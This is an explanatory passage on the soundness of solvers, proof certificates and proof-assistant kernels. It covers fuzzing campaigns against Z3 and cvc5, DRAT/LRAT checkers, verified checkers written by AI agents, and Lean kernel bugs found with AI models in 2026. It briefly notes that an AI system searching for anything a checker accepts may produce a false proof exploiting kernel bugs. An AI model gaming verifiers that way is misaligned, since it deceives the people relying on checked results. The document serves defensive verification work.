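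Mansur and colleagues ran STORM on seven solvers and found 29 critical bugs in three of them. STORM rearranges parts of real formulas, so its tests can look like real problems. When the team reported one formula, a Z3 developer thought it came from a tool he had written for his PhD.

Later campaigns used language models. Early attempts asked a model to write whole formulas, but about half of these were invalid. In *Once4All*, Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025) instead had GPT-4 read the solvers' documentation and write small programs that generate pieces of formulas. Their tool inserts these pieces into existing formulas and compares the answers of Z3 and cvc5, the successor to CVC4. The language model is needed only at the start, so running the tests takes little compute. For features that only one solver has, the tool compares different versions of that solver, so it can't detect an error present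 in all of them.

In about ten million tests, Sun and colleagues found 727 formulas that triggered a bug. These led to 45 reports, of which the developers confirmed 43. Only four reports concerned soundness bugs, while 35 concerned crashes. Most of the bugs existed only in development versions, although three in Z3 were more than six years old.

| Campaign | How it finds errors | Solvers tested | Soundness bugs |
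|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic fusion (2020) | Known answers | Z3, CVC4 | 30 |
| STORM (2020) | Known answers, all satisfiable | Seven solvers | 29 |
| OpFuzz (2020) | Comparison of solvers | Z3, CVC4 | 184 |
| Once4All (2025) | Comparison of solvers or versions | Z3, cvc5 | 4 |

The rows are not directly comparable. All 29 of STORM's bugs are wrong "unsatisfiable" answers, while OpFuzz's 184 also include wrong "satisfiable" answers. The figure for Once4All counts reported bugs, while the others count confirmed ones. The number in the last row may be small partly because developers had already fixed most of the bugs found in earlier campaigns. When Sun and colleagues ran six older tools on recent versions of the solvers for 24 hours, none found more than three distinct bugs.

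### Bugs in a theorem prover

In *Testing a Saturation-Based Theorem Prover*, Reger, Suda and Voronkov (2017) describe bugs in their own theorem prover, Vampire. Vampire proves a conjecture by assuming the conjecture is false and deriving consequences from that assumption and the premises until it reaches a contradiction. A single unsound step can therefore produce a false "theorem", just as it can produce a false "unsatisfiable" in a solver.

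Vampire has so many settings that nobody could test every combination. Reger and colleagues therefore picked settings and problems at random and ran about a million checks a day on a computer cluster. Some bugs still remained for a long time.

One of these errors came from a shortcut that Vampire's developers expected to improve its performance. Provers replace statements of the form "there is a..." with names. Suppose that every ward has a nurse in charge, and that each of these nurses has a locker. The prover can call the nurse f(ward) and the locker g(ward), since both may differ from ward to ward. The shortcut dropped the ward from a name when the statement being replaced did not mention the ward. "This nurse has a locker" mentions only the nurse, so the shortcut named the locker g, as if all the nurses had the same one. If another premise is that nurses never share lockers, Vampire can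 derive a contradiction from true statements. Performance did improve, because Vampire was now solving slightly easier problems than the ones it had been given. The developers noticed the error only when they examined a proof for another reason.

Another bug was in one of the arithmetic axioms that Vampire adds to a problem. The axiom should have been "x is not at least 0, or the absolute value of −x is x", but the developers left out the "not". Without it, both parts are false for x = −1, so Vampire could derive a contradiction from its own arithmetic, whatever the user's premises were.

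Such a fault can stay hidden because a prover that proves everything gives the right answer for every true theorem. It gives a wrong answer only when the conjecture does not follow from the axioms, and the developers' test set had no problems of that kind that used the feature. The developers later added a check that every proof uses at least one formula from the user's input.

Vampire also used Z3 incorrectly. SMT-LIB lets a solver give any value to a division by zero, but Vampire's developers had not allowed for this, so a correct answer from Z3 led to an unsound step in Vampire. Another program can check many of Vampire's steps one at a time, but this did not cover steps that introduce new names or steps that Vampire passed to a solver. Some proof assistants can rebuild a prover's argument in their own kernels, but users can skip this step, and the kernels can have bugs too.

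### A test that found no unsound result

In *Model-Based Testing of an Intermediate Verifier Using Executable Operational Semantics*, Losavio, Paganoni and Furia (2025) tested Boogie, a program verifier that uses Z3. They generated three million random programs in a small part of Boogie's language. The programs contain assertions, statements that should be true whenever the program reaches them. They ran each valid program step by step according to a formal definition of the language, then asked Boogie to verify it. Boogie was unsound if it accepted a program in which an assertion had failed during the run.

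Boogie accepted none of the 667,408 programs in which an assertion failed. It rejected 667,397 and ran out of time on the other 11. If Boogie wrongly accepted one in 220,000 such programs, this test would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Boogie rejected 65,347 correct programs, about 20% of the total. This is a failure of completeness, and much of it is expected because Boogie often needs the programmer to state what stays true throughout a loop, and the random programs contained no such statements. Some rejections were harder to excuse, including one in which Boogie reported a failed assertion inside a loop that could never run.

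Losavio and colleagues warn that random programs like these are unlikely to expose soundness bugs in the solver, because triggering such bugs usually takes specially constructed formulas. The programs used only true-or-false values and integers, not the text operations that caused trouble in the solver campaigns. The test also used Z3 4.8.8, which is older than the 4.14.0 release that Sun and colleagues used in part of their work. The older version probably still contained soundness bugs that developers have since fixed, but none of them affected any of these programs' results.

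### What bug counts say about ordinary use

A bug count measures how many separate faults testers found in the code, not how often users get a wrong answer. One fault may affect thousands of everyday formulas, while another may appear only with a combination that no user writes. The counts also depend on where testers look. Winterer and colleagues put equal effort into both solvers and found more than twice as many bugs in Z3, but Z3 has nearly twice as much code. Most of the bugs they counted are now fixed, so a solver with a high count may be safer than one that nobody has tested.

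Wrong answers appear to be rare on familiar problems. The campaigns started from large public collections of formulas, and Winterer and colleagues very rarely found one that triggered a bug before they changed it. None of the original formulas exposed the 29 bugs that STORM found. However, solver developers already test their programs on these collections, so a company's own formulas could trigger more bugs. Errors do still occur on such collections. Reger and colleagues report that solvers in the 2016 SMT competition gave conflicting answers on 73 problems, and that three solvers were responsible.

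In bug reports from before these campaigns, Winterer and colleagues counted fewer than 150 soundness bugs in Z3 (April 2015 to October 2019) and fewer than 50 in CVC4 (July 2010 to October 2019). Programs that used the solvers had exposed nearly all of them. The counts exclude errors that nobody noticed, and a wrong "unsatisfiable" is especially easy to miss.

The risk also depends on the kind of formula. Of the 157 soundness bugs that OpFuzz found in Z3, 56 were in reasoning about text and about 50 were in arithmetic that multiplies variables together. Only two were in the simple integer arithmetic used by the hospital's query about passes. An access policy that compares folder names or web addresses relies on the less reliable text reasoning. If outsiders can choose some of that text, an attacker who knows of a bug needs only one name or address that triggers it, so an average error rate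 offers little reassurance.

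## Certificates that let a small program check a solver's answer

Proving an entire solver correct would rule out such bugs, but the leading SMT solvers are very large. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones et al., 2026) counts 519,367 lines of code in Z3 and 358,294 in cvc5. Some researchers have instead trusted the solver and stated that assumption. *Incremental SAT Library Integration Using Abstract Stobjs* (Swords, 2018) connected SAT solvers to the theorem prover ACL2 so that users could prove their programs correct, "as long as the library is bug-free".

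Certificates, such as those for unsolvable planning problems, remove the need to assume that the solver is correct. A false answer has no valid derivation, so a sound checker rejects any certificate a faulty solver writes for one. The solver can be large and complicated because only the checker has to be correct, and a checker can be small enough to prove correct.

### A refutation in two steps

Suppose x stands for "Ana works on Monday" and y for "Ben works on Monday". A ward has four rules:

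1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

Rules 1 and 4 require exactly one of them to work, while rules 2 and 3 require both or neither, so no rota is possible. Each rule is a clause, a list of alternatives of which at least one must be true. A solver can prove that the four clauses conflict by adding two more:

| Number | New clause | Hints |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | x | 1, 2 |
| 6 | (empty) | 5, 3, 4 |

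An empty clause has no alternatives, so it can't be true. Deriving it proves that the original clauses contradict each other. To check a new clause, the checker assumes that all its alternatives are false, and then reads the clauses listed as hints, in order, until it reaches a contradiction. For clause 5:

1. Assume that x is false.
2. In clause 1, only y remains, so y must be true.
3. In clause 2, x is false and "not y" is false, so nothing remains. This is a contradiction, so x must be true, and the checker adds clause 5.

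For clause 6, there are no alternatives to assume false:

1. Clause 5 makes x true.
2. In clause 3, "not x" is false, so y must be true.
3. In clause 4, both alternatives are false. The checker has reached a contradiction and accepts the proof.

At each hint, the checker crosses out the false alternatives and counts the rest. If one remains, it must be true. If none remains, the step is proved. If two or more remain, the hint is wrong and the checker rejects the proof. The checker never has to choose a value or look for a useful clause.

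### DRAT and LRAT

This example uses the logic of the LRAT format, which Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016). With x written as 1 and 0 marking the end of each list, an LRAT file would contain the lines `5 1 0 1 2 0` and `6 0 5 3 4 0`.

An older format, DRAT, has no hints. Its file would contain only the new clauses, `1 0` and `0`, and the checker would have to find clauses 1 and 2 itself. That is easy with four clauses, but a single step in a large proof can involve thousands of forced values. DRAT was easy for developers to support, however, because a solver does little more than print each clause it learns.

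Cruz-Filipe and colleagues combined the two formats. The solver writes a DRAT proof. An unverified program called DRAT-trim then searches for the hints and writes an LRAT proof, which a verified checker checks against the original formula. Nobody has to trust DRAT-trim, because the verified checker will reject a wrong hint. They tested this on part of a computer proof about Pythagorean triples, with 68,667 added clauses. A checker verified in ACL2 took less than nine seconds, almost as fast as DRAT-trim. Another, verified in the proof assistant Coq, took 8 minutes and 25 seconds. Some newer solvers, including CaDiCaL, can write LRAT proofs directly.

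Both formats also let the solver add clauses that the formula does not entail. Suppose a formula contains the clause "a or b" and never contains "not a". The solver may add the clause "a", even though b alone could be true. Any assignment that satisfies the formula still does so after a changes to true, so adding the clause can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, and a refutation requires only that of each step.

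### Why other reasoning is harder to certify

This last kind of step becomes unsound when the variables stand for statements about numbers. For example, if a means "h > 5", b means "k > 5" and c means "h ≤ 3", then h = 0 and k = 6 satisfy the formula "(a or b) and c". But because "not a" never appears in the formula, the rule would let a solver add "h > 5", which contradicts "h ≤ 3", and the solver would wrongly conclude that the formula is unsatisfiable. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) excludes these steps from SMT certificates for this reason.

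An SMT certificate must also justify facts about numbers, text and other data. A list of multipliers can justify facts in linear arithmetic. For example, the hospital's conditions for visitor's passes, p ≤ 14 and h − p ≤ 8, rule out an attempt at 23:00 or later (h ≥ 23). To prove this, the certificate gives each of the three inequalities a multiplier, here 1. The checker multiplies each inequality by its multiplier, adds the results and gets 0 ≤ −1, which is false. Facts about other kinds of data need other kinds of justification, each with its own rule in the checker.

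Preprocessing complicates certificates because the solver may change the problem before the search begins. In *Practically Feasible Proof Logging for Pseudo-Boolean Optimization*, Koops, Le Berre and colleagues added certificates to Sat4j, a 20-year-old solver with more than 30 ways of representing constraints, each with its own simplification rules. If Sat4j drops a variable that must be 0 and the certificate doesn't record this, later steps refer to a constraint that the checker doesn't have, and the checker rejects them.

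Solvers also save time by ignoring solutions that differ from others only by a swap. If Ana and Ben have the same skills and contracts, a solver may require that Ana's first shift be no later than Ben's. This requirement doesn't follow from the original rules, because it excludes some valid rotas. The certificate therefore has to prove that an equally good rota remains whenever a valid one exists. *Faster Certified Symmetry Breaking Using Orders With Auxiliary Variables* (2025) extends two proof checkers, one of them formally verified, to handle more of this reasoning.

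### Certificates for SMT solvers

Shah and colleagues describe several competing proof formats. Z3's format records reasoning in large steps and does not cover all of the solver's features. cvc5 can write proofs in several formats, including CPC and Alethe. Alethe has a separate checker called Carcara but supports fewer subjects than CPC. Writing proofs slows a solver down and can require it to turn off some optimisations. According to Shah and colleagues, program verifiers do not check the solvers' proofs.

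In tests on queries from three program verifiers, with a limit of 60 seconds per query, turning on proof production reduced the share of Dafny queries that Z3 solved from 98.0% to 66.5%. The share fell only from 99.8% to 97.7% on a set of Verus queries and hardly changed on F\* queries.

Their own solver, Sundance, has 13,612 lines of code and always writes a proof. It uses an extension of DRAT called eDRAT, which records each fact from arithmetic or another subject as a labelled clause. The format can't describe preprocessing, but Sundance does little of it. Sundance solved 73.7% of the Dafny queries and 90.2% of the Verus queries, but only 56.7% of the F\* queries. All the queries came from projects that programmers had already verified with Z3, which gives Z3 an advantage over every other solver when it runs without writing proofs.

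A checker called Valido accepted the proofs of all Sundance's "unsatisfiable" answers except one, on which it ran out of time. Valido can pass the labelled facts to other SMT solvers for confirmation, but those solvers then become part of the trusted base (all the components whose errors could make a false result pass as verified).

### Constraint and optimisation problems

A claim that a solution is optimal needs a proof that no better one exists. *The Refutation Gap* (Pandey, 2026) gives an example from encryption hardware. Since 2001, researchers have reduced the smallest known circuit for one part of the AES encryption standard from 108 gates to 88. Anyone can test the 88-gate circuit, but nobody has published a useful lower limit on the number of gates needed, so 88 might be close to the minimum or far above it.

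Pandey certified 121 optimality results for smaller circuits. A simple counting argument settled ten of them, and DRAT proofs covered the other 111. The proofs confirmed all the earlier answers, and checking took 1.9 times as long as solving. The largest proof took 440 seconds to check. The checker, DRAT-trim, rejected proofs that Pandey's usual solver, CaDiCaL, produced through a standard Python interface. The rejections left CaDiCaL's answers unconfirmed but did not show that they were wrong, and Pandey had to switch to another solver.

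Many optimisation problems use weighted constraints instead of clauses. In this example from Koops and colleagues, each variable is 0 or 1:

- A: 2x + 2y + 2z + u + v ≥ 5
- B: 2(1 − x) + 2(1 − y) + 2(1 − z) + u + v ≥ 5

Constraint A requires at least two of x, y and z to be 1, and B requires at least two of them to be 0, so there is no solution. The SAT method of following forced values gets nowhere, because neither constraint forces any variable. Ordinary linear arithmetic also finds no contradiction, since x = y = z = ½ and u = v = 1 satisfies both constraints. The certificate therefore has to list the operations:

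1. Since u + v is at most 2, A gives 2x + 2y + 2z ≥ 3.
2. Divide by 2. The left side is a whole number, so round up to get x + y + z ≥ 2.
3. Double this and add it to B. The variables x, y and z cancel, which leaves 6 + u + v ≥ 9.
4. This requires u + v ≥ 3, which is impossible.

VeriPB is a proof format and checker for reasoning of this kind. For an optimisation problem, a VeriPB proof can contain a solution and the derivation of a matching lower bound on the objective value. VeriPB also handles some purely logical problems better than DRAT. *Certifying Parity Reasoning Efficiently Using Pseudo-Boolean Proofs* (2022) uses it to certify reasoning about whether an odd or even number of variables is true, where earlier DRAT methods had prohibitive overhead.

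VeriPB, which is not formally verified, fills in the details that the solver left out. A verified program called CakePB then checks the result, much as a verified LRAT checker checks DRAT-trim's output.

Two papers measure the overhead of certification for MaxSAT problems, which ask for an assignment that satisfies as many constraints as possible. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) covers problems with one objective, and *Certifying Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability* (2025) covers problems with several.

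| Problem | Extra time to write the proof | Checking time relative to solving time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Usually under 10% | Up to about 10 times | Koops and colleagues |
| Weighted constraints, one objective | Not listed here | Up to 20 times | Koops and colleagues |
| MaxSAT, one objective | 19% (median) | 43 times (median) | *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* |
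| MaxSAT, several objectives | 14–29% (averages) | About 10 to 30 times (average) | *Certifying Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability* |

The solvers and test problems differ, so the rows can only be compared roughly. Writing a proof usually adds little time, and most of the extra time goes to checking it. The medians don't reflect the worst cases. For 10% of the problems with one objective, the MaxSAT solver took more than 4.6 times as long when it wrote a proof. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving* describes its checking times as too long for practical use, while Koops and colleagues describe theirs as practical.

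Certificates can also help developers repair a solver. Koops and colleagues found bugs in their solver RoundingSat that extensive testing had missed. Some of these bugs made its reasoning weaker than intended but not unsound, so testing only for wrong answers would not have revealed them.

### Checkers written by AI agents

Philipp's November 2026 preprint describes checkers for SAT solvers, SMT solvers and answer-set solvers. An answer-set program consists of rules that may contain negation, and an answer set is a set of conclusions that the rules support without circular reasoning. AI agents wrote all the code and proofs. A human decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code or proofs.

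For most kinds of certificate, the agents produced two checkers:

1. They wrote a specification in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and proved that whenever the checker accepts a certificate, the solver's claim is true. Isabelle then generated a working program from the definitions.
2. Separate agents wrote a faster checker in the programming language Rust and verified it with Verus.

Verus relies on Z3, so a bug in Z3 could have let a faulty checker pass. The agents modified Z3 to write certificates, and ran the checkers on every query that Verus had sent to Z3 while verifying the checkers. This avoids a circular argument because the proofs of the Isabelle checkers don't depend on Z3. If Z3 can't justify a step, it marks a gap, and the checker does not certify any answer that depends on it.

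The checkers certified all 3,726 SMT queries from 20 Rust packages. Both SMT checkers accepted 3,710 of them, and a separate checker for bit operations accepted the other 16. Certification took 1,345 seconds in total and Verus's own verification took 1,405, but one package accounts for 1,291 of Verus's seconds. For the other 19 packages together, certification took 602 seconds, about five times as long as verification, which took 114. These times come from one laptop that was also doing other work.

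For answer-set programs, the agents modified a solver called clingo. The modified solver wrote no proof in 322 of 16,015 runs because the proof format did not support the chosen options. Both checkers accepted the proofs from 15,662 of the remaining 15,693 runs, and the other 31 runs produced no valid proof. In 6,832 of the 15,693 runs, clingo returned an answer set, which is easy to check without a certificate. In the rest, its answer was that no answer set existed or that one was optimal.

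On 65 large proofs, the verified LRAT checker matched the speed of lrat-trim, an unverified checker, when both used one processor thread.

These results come from a single-author preprint, and the SMT test programs were the project's own. Three of the 20 packages were the checkers themselves, nine came from an earlier tutorial by Philipp, and an agent had written the other eight to explore Verus's features before the certificate format existed. The 100% success rate shows that the format covers the code it was designed for, but it doesn't show how the format would perform on other people's programs.

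All the agents also used models from one family, nearly always the same model. An agent that reviews a specification may therefore miss the same mistakes as the agent that wrote it. Using different proof tools for the two checkers reduces this risk for the proofs, but not for the specifications or for the unverified code that reads input files.

Philipp also tested the project's safeguards by planting faults. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, but the ordinary programs that checked the agents' work missed some faults. Philipp fixed these gaps and repeated the test with the same faults, so the second test does not show how the safeguards would handle new ones.

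### Wrong answers and false proofs

The project also found wrong answers in existing solvers. One Z3 bug involved a formula about finite sets, which required a set B to contain 0, to have no members other than 0, 1, 2 and 3, and to have four members when combined in a union with itself. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} meets all these conditions, but Z3 returned "unsatisfiable" under its default settings. On another formula about sets, Z3 returned "satisfiable" when no solution existed.

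The answer-set solver clasp, which is part of clingo, returned "unsatisfiable" for a program with two answer sets. On a related program, clasp reported a solution as optimal when a better one existed. The bug affects people who write or generate clasp's input directly. Ordinary clingo users would not have met it, because the component that prepares their programs rewrites the kind of rule that triggers it. Philipp also reports wrong "unsatisfiable" answers from Boolector and Bitwuzla, two solvers for operations on bits.

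Three proof checkers accepted proofs that satisfiable formulas were unsatisfiable:

- **lrat-check**, which comes with DRAT-trim, accepted an empty clause with no hints. A one-line file could therefore "refute" a satisfiable formula.
- **lrat-trim** accepted a proof that used "x or not x" as if it forced a value. This clause is always true and forces nothing.
- **DRAT-trim** read the number 010 as 8, because some programming languages treat a leading zero as a sign of base 8. Given the clauses "variable 8 is true" and "variable 010 is false", it reported a contradiction, although the second clause concerns variable 10.

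Pandey's 111 refutations depend on DRAT-trim, but this bug affects them only if their files contain numbers with leading zeros, which programs seldom write. The lrat-check bug is more serious because the program accepted a proof with no hints, and following hints is its whole purpose.

Philipp reported most of these bugs on 18 November 2026. Three days later, clasp's developers had fixed both bugs reported to them, and Z3's developers had closed all three reports they received, two with a fix. The developer of lrat-trim confirmed the bug in that program, which was no longer in the development version. The new DRAT-trim report had received no reply, and someone else had already reported the lrat-check bug.

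### A valid proof of a different problem

A certificate can be valid and still not support the solver's answer. SMT solvers let users add an assumption temporarily and then withdraw it. Philipp gave Sundance the following instructions:

1. Temporarily assume that x = 1.
2. Withdraw that assumption.
3. Assume that x = 2.
4. Decide whether the current assumptions are satisfiable.

The problem was satisfiable, because the assumption x = 1 had been withdrawn and only x = 2 was still in force. Sundance ignored the withdrawal, combined both assumptions and returned "unsatisfiable". Its certificate correctly proved that x can't be both 1 and 2, and Philipp's verified LRAT checker accepted it. Sundance's developers plan to fix the bug.

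To fix this, the checker should read the user's original input, work out which assumptions are in force, and accept a certificate only if every premise is one of them. Philipp's SMT checkers do this, while the LRAT checker reads only the clauses it receives. The verifier in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* similarly confirms that the constraints in a certificate encode the original planning task.

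The original input may be a translation. Verus turns a Rust program into an SMT query in several stages, and Philipp's agents built a program that checks the last stage for every query. The earlier stages remain unchecked, and Philipp knows of three bugs in them, each of which can make Verus accept a false claim about a program. In such a case, the query is unsatisfiable and its certificate is valid, but the Rust program does not do what its author claims. Comparing each stage with the one before it would catch these errors, but someone first has to define exactly what a Rust program means.

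When a problem starts as a description in ordinary language, there is no formal version to compare the first translation with. *RPX* (2026) certifies that an optimisation model rewritten by an AI agent corresponds to an earlier version of the model. A separate check is needed to determine whether the earlier version matches the user's description.

### A correct check with the wrong verdict

A proof about a checker usually covers the part that decides whether a certificate is valid, but not the part that prints the verdict, where an error can reverse a correct decision. Early in Philipp's project, a version of the checker with its two endings swapped still passed verification, even though it printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected.

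To prevent this, the agents extended the proof to the point where the program prints its verdict. The program may now call the function that prints "verified" only where Verus can prove that the solver's claim is true. Verus rejected all 23 versions in which the agents deliberately put errors in this part of the checkers. The few lines that display the text are still unproved, so the project keeps a fingerprint of the files containing them and raises an alarm if those files change.

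A person or script can also misread a correct verdict. In two early tests, a checker correctly signalled that it had rejected a bad certificate, but the test misread the signal as an acceptance.

### A mistaken specification

A checker proved correct against a mistaken specification can accept false claims even though the proof is valid. Published standards contain mistakes too. Philipp found a misplaced bracket in the SMT-LIB standard's definition of one operation. The standard's text on converting bits to a floating-point number, read literally, gives different results from Z3 on 12,867 inputs. In both cases the project had to work out the intended meaning.

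A short specification is easier to review. The agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust, but the specifications and their copies for Verus take up about 5,100. The Isabelle specification for LRAT is only 26 lines long.

Reviewers can also test a specification by running it on small cases. The project used its definition of an answer set to compute the answer sets of 958 small programs, and all the results matched clingo's. This kind of differential testing can miss a mistake that the specification and the solver share.

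The specification of the language that Verus uses just before the final SMT query was harder to get right. It failed four of six reviews by separate agents, although the project's own validation program had reported complete success in every round. In the fourth round, a reviewer built an example in which two components interpreted the same name differently, and the system certified a false claim.

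## Errors in the proof checker itself

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs, including proofs that other programs are correct. Its kernel checks each proof much as a small checker checks a solver's certificate, but it must handle richer reasoning about functions, infinite sets and definitions that refer to themselves. This takes more code, some of which can be wrong. During 2026, people working with AI models found a series of errors in the kernel of Lean, a widely used proof assistant. In November, the kernel's acceptance became the main evidence for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no human yet fully understands.

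### What a kernel does

A person or an AI model writes a Lean proof in a convenient language that leaves out routine steps, and a large program called the elaborator turns it into a complete proof in a much simpler language. The kernel then checks the complete proof. If the elaborator makes a mistake, a sound kernel rejects the result, so only the kernel has to be correct.

Lean's kernel checks a proof the way a type checker checks a program. Suppose the hospital writes its access rules in Lean. The rule that anyone on the ward team may open the records becomes a function that takes a person and a proof that this person is on the team, and returns a proof that the person may open the records. To prove that Ana may open them, a user supplies Ana and the proof of her membership, and the kernel checks that the second input proves she is on the team. Without that check, a user could supply a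 cleaner's name and Ana's proof, and get a proof that the cleaner may open the records.

*The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* compares this design with the one Isabelle uses, where programs can create theorems only by calling a small set of trusted functions. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) instead produce a proof that people can store and recheck with a different kernel. Neither design guarantees soundness, because trusted functions and type checks can both have bugs.

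Lean's library contains a statement named False, whose definition provides no way to prove it. If a kernel ever accepts a proof of False, every statement becomes provable. The reason is easiest to see with a contradiction. Suppose the kernel has accepted both "Ben is an auditor" and "Ben is not an auditor":

1. From the first statement, it follows that Ben is an auditor or 2 + 2 = 5, because one true alternative is enough.
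2. The second statement rules out the first alternative.
3. Only 2 + 2 = 5 remains.

Any other statement could take the place of 2 + 2 = 5. Lean has a built-in function that takes a proof of False and returns a proof of any statement the user chooses.

A soundness bug in a proof checker's kernel does not make existing theorems false. A proof that doesn't rely on the bug is still valid, and users can confirm this by rechecking it with a repaired kernel. Until they do, the old kernel's acceptance of a proof from an untrusted source is weak evidence that the proof is valid.

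### A false refutation of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture, which is nearly a century old, is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 under repeated use of a simple rule. If the number is even, halve it, and if it is odd, multiply it by three and add one. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. It had no missing steps, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian quotes Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, on what followed. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later and released it the same day. The argument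 did not depend on anything about the Collatz conjecture, and the same method could just as easily have proved the conjecture true.

The bug was in the kernel's treatment of inductive types, which a user defines by listing the ways to build their members. For example, a user might define a folder as a name together with a list of folders. This is a nested definition, because "folder" appears inside another type, "list of folders". Lean's kernel handles such a definition in three steps:

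1. It creates an auxiliary type to stand for "list of folders" and rewrites the definition with it.
2. It checks the types in the rewritten definition.
3. It generates the rules for reasoning about folders.

Some types have a parameter that doesn't appear in any of their contents. The auxiliary type omits such a parameter, so whatever the user had supplied for it disappeared in step 1, and the kernel never checked it in step 2. It remained in the original definition, so the kernel could accept a definition containing a meaningless expression. Kumar's proof derived False from such a definition.

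Nanoda did check this expression, but it had an unrelated bug. The expression contained a projection, which extracts one field from a record, such as the date of birth from a patient's file. Nanoda did not verify that the projection named the right type of record. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report about Lean. Kumar's proof exploited both bugs, because Lean's kernel never checked the expression and the old version of nanoda accepted it. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both bugs surfaced together because models strong enough to find them had become available.

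De Moura classed the fault as a bug in the implementation rather than a flaw in Lean's logic. People writing ordinary Lean code could not have triggered it by accident, because the elaborator checks the same expression and rejects it. A program had to pass a definition directly to the kernel to reach the bug. The elaborator's check therefore protects mathematicians working on their own proofs, but not people who receive proofs from strangers or AI systems. Those people are supposed to run comparator, which confirms that a submission proves exactly the intended statement. The Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), warn that the bug worked even when comparator was used, and advise people who check possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda too.

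### What the other bugs put at risk

The Collatz case was one of several that year. Each date in the table is the release date of the first stable Lean version with a fix.

| Error | Location | What it put at risk | What it did not affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined variables (22 July) | Kernel | Checks in the same process as a malicious program | Checks with comparator |
| Nested types (28 July) | Kernel | Checks with comparator, even with an old nanoda added | Ordinary source code, current nanoda |
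| Unclear propositions (21 August) | Kernel | Lean's kernel and nanoda | Probably lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean |
| Order of comparisons (21 August) | Kernel | Lean's kernel | nanoda |
| Reference counting (21 August) | Runtime software | Lean's kernel, on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory | Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime |
| String slicing (14 September) | Compiled code | Proofs that rely on compiled code | Lean's kernel |

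Patrick Hulin found the first of these with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The kernel failed to reject some definitions that contained variables with no meaning. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit this only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted.

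After the Collatz case, the developers reviewed the kernel and made further repairs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists 12 kernel changes, including the two July fixes. Five fixed definite soundness bugs, one fixed a possible soundness bug, and most of the rest added precautions. Only two of the bugs affected people who used comparator.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more routes to False, which he had found with the company's internal models. One involved extracting data from proofs. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so users must not be able to extract the data that went into a proof. Suppose one proof that "some number exists" uses 0 and another uses 1. If a user could extract the number from each, the equality of the proofs would give 0 = 1. The kernel therefore checks whether an expression is a proposition before allowing data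 to be extracted. When it could not determine this, it assumed the expression was not a proposition and skipped the safeguard. This resembles negation as failure in a rule engine. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), nanoda also accepted the resulting proof of False.

The second route used a shortcut for comparing expressions. The kernel's equality test is sound but incomplete, so it can confirm that a equals b and that b equals c but fail to confirm that a equals c. To save time, the kernel stored successful comparisons and chained them together, so whether it accepted a and c as equal depended on which comparisons it had made earlier. A specially built input used this to make the kernel generate two parts of a definition that disagreed. The developers replaced the chains with a record of individual comparisons.

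The third route was in the runtime, the software that manages memory while Lean runs. The runtime counts the references to each object and frees the object's memory when none remain. If the count grew too large for its 32 bits, it wrapped around, and Lean could free memory that the kernel was still using. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) explains that all three routes needed a deliberately constructed input, so they matter to people who check untrusted proofs but not to those who only compile their own code.

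Proof assistants other than Lean also have such problems. Testers using Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, reportedly found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel in 2026. Such bugs threaten proofs in Rocq, but not proofs checked in Lean or Isabelle.

The string-slicing fault shows that software outside the kernel can also make Lean accept a false theorem. The security company Trail of Bits found the fault while reviewing code with GPT-5.6, and demonstrated it in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. Lean has two descriptions of the function that cuts a piece out of a text, a logical definition for use in proofs and compiled code for speed. For a one-character piece at an enormous position, the definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Lean's native_decide command lets a user accept the result of compiled code as a proof step. Anyone who combined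 the two results could prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from that prove anything.

The kernel itself made no mistake here. When a proof relies on compiled code, Lean adds the result as an axiom, an assumption that the kernel accepts without proof. The false proof of Fermat's theorem therefore depended on an extra axiom besides Lean's three standard ones. Anyone who displayed the proof's list of axioms would have seen it, but users who check only whether Lean accepts a proof could miss it.

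### Why independent kernels can share errors

People often recommend a second kernel because two programs are unlikely to contain the same mistake. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives this reason for trusting large computer-checked proofs. De Moura also argued that the Collatz case supports independent kernels, because it took two different bugs to make both programs fail. Users running a current version of nanoda would have been safe.

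Checking a proof with two kernels protects well against accidental errors. If each kernel accepted one faulty proof in 10,000, and their errors were independent, both would accept only one in 100 million. But someone who knows of a bug in each kernel can write a single proof that exploits both bugs and passes every time. An AI system that searches for anything the checkers will accept may find such a proof without anyone intending it.

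The errors are also not always independent. The same bug about unclear propositions appeared in both Lean's kernel and nanoda, although nanoda is a separate implementation in another language. This may be because programmers find the same parts of a task difficult, as the earlier experiment with separately written programs suggested. Copying is a clearer cause, and using several kernels adds little assurance if they began as copies of one another. Lean4lean's code for inductive types was ported from Lean's kernel, so it inherited the bug from the Collatz case.

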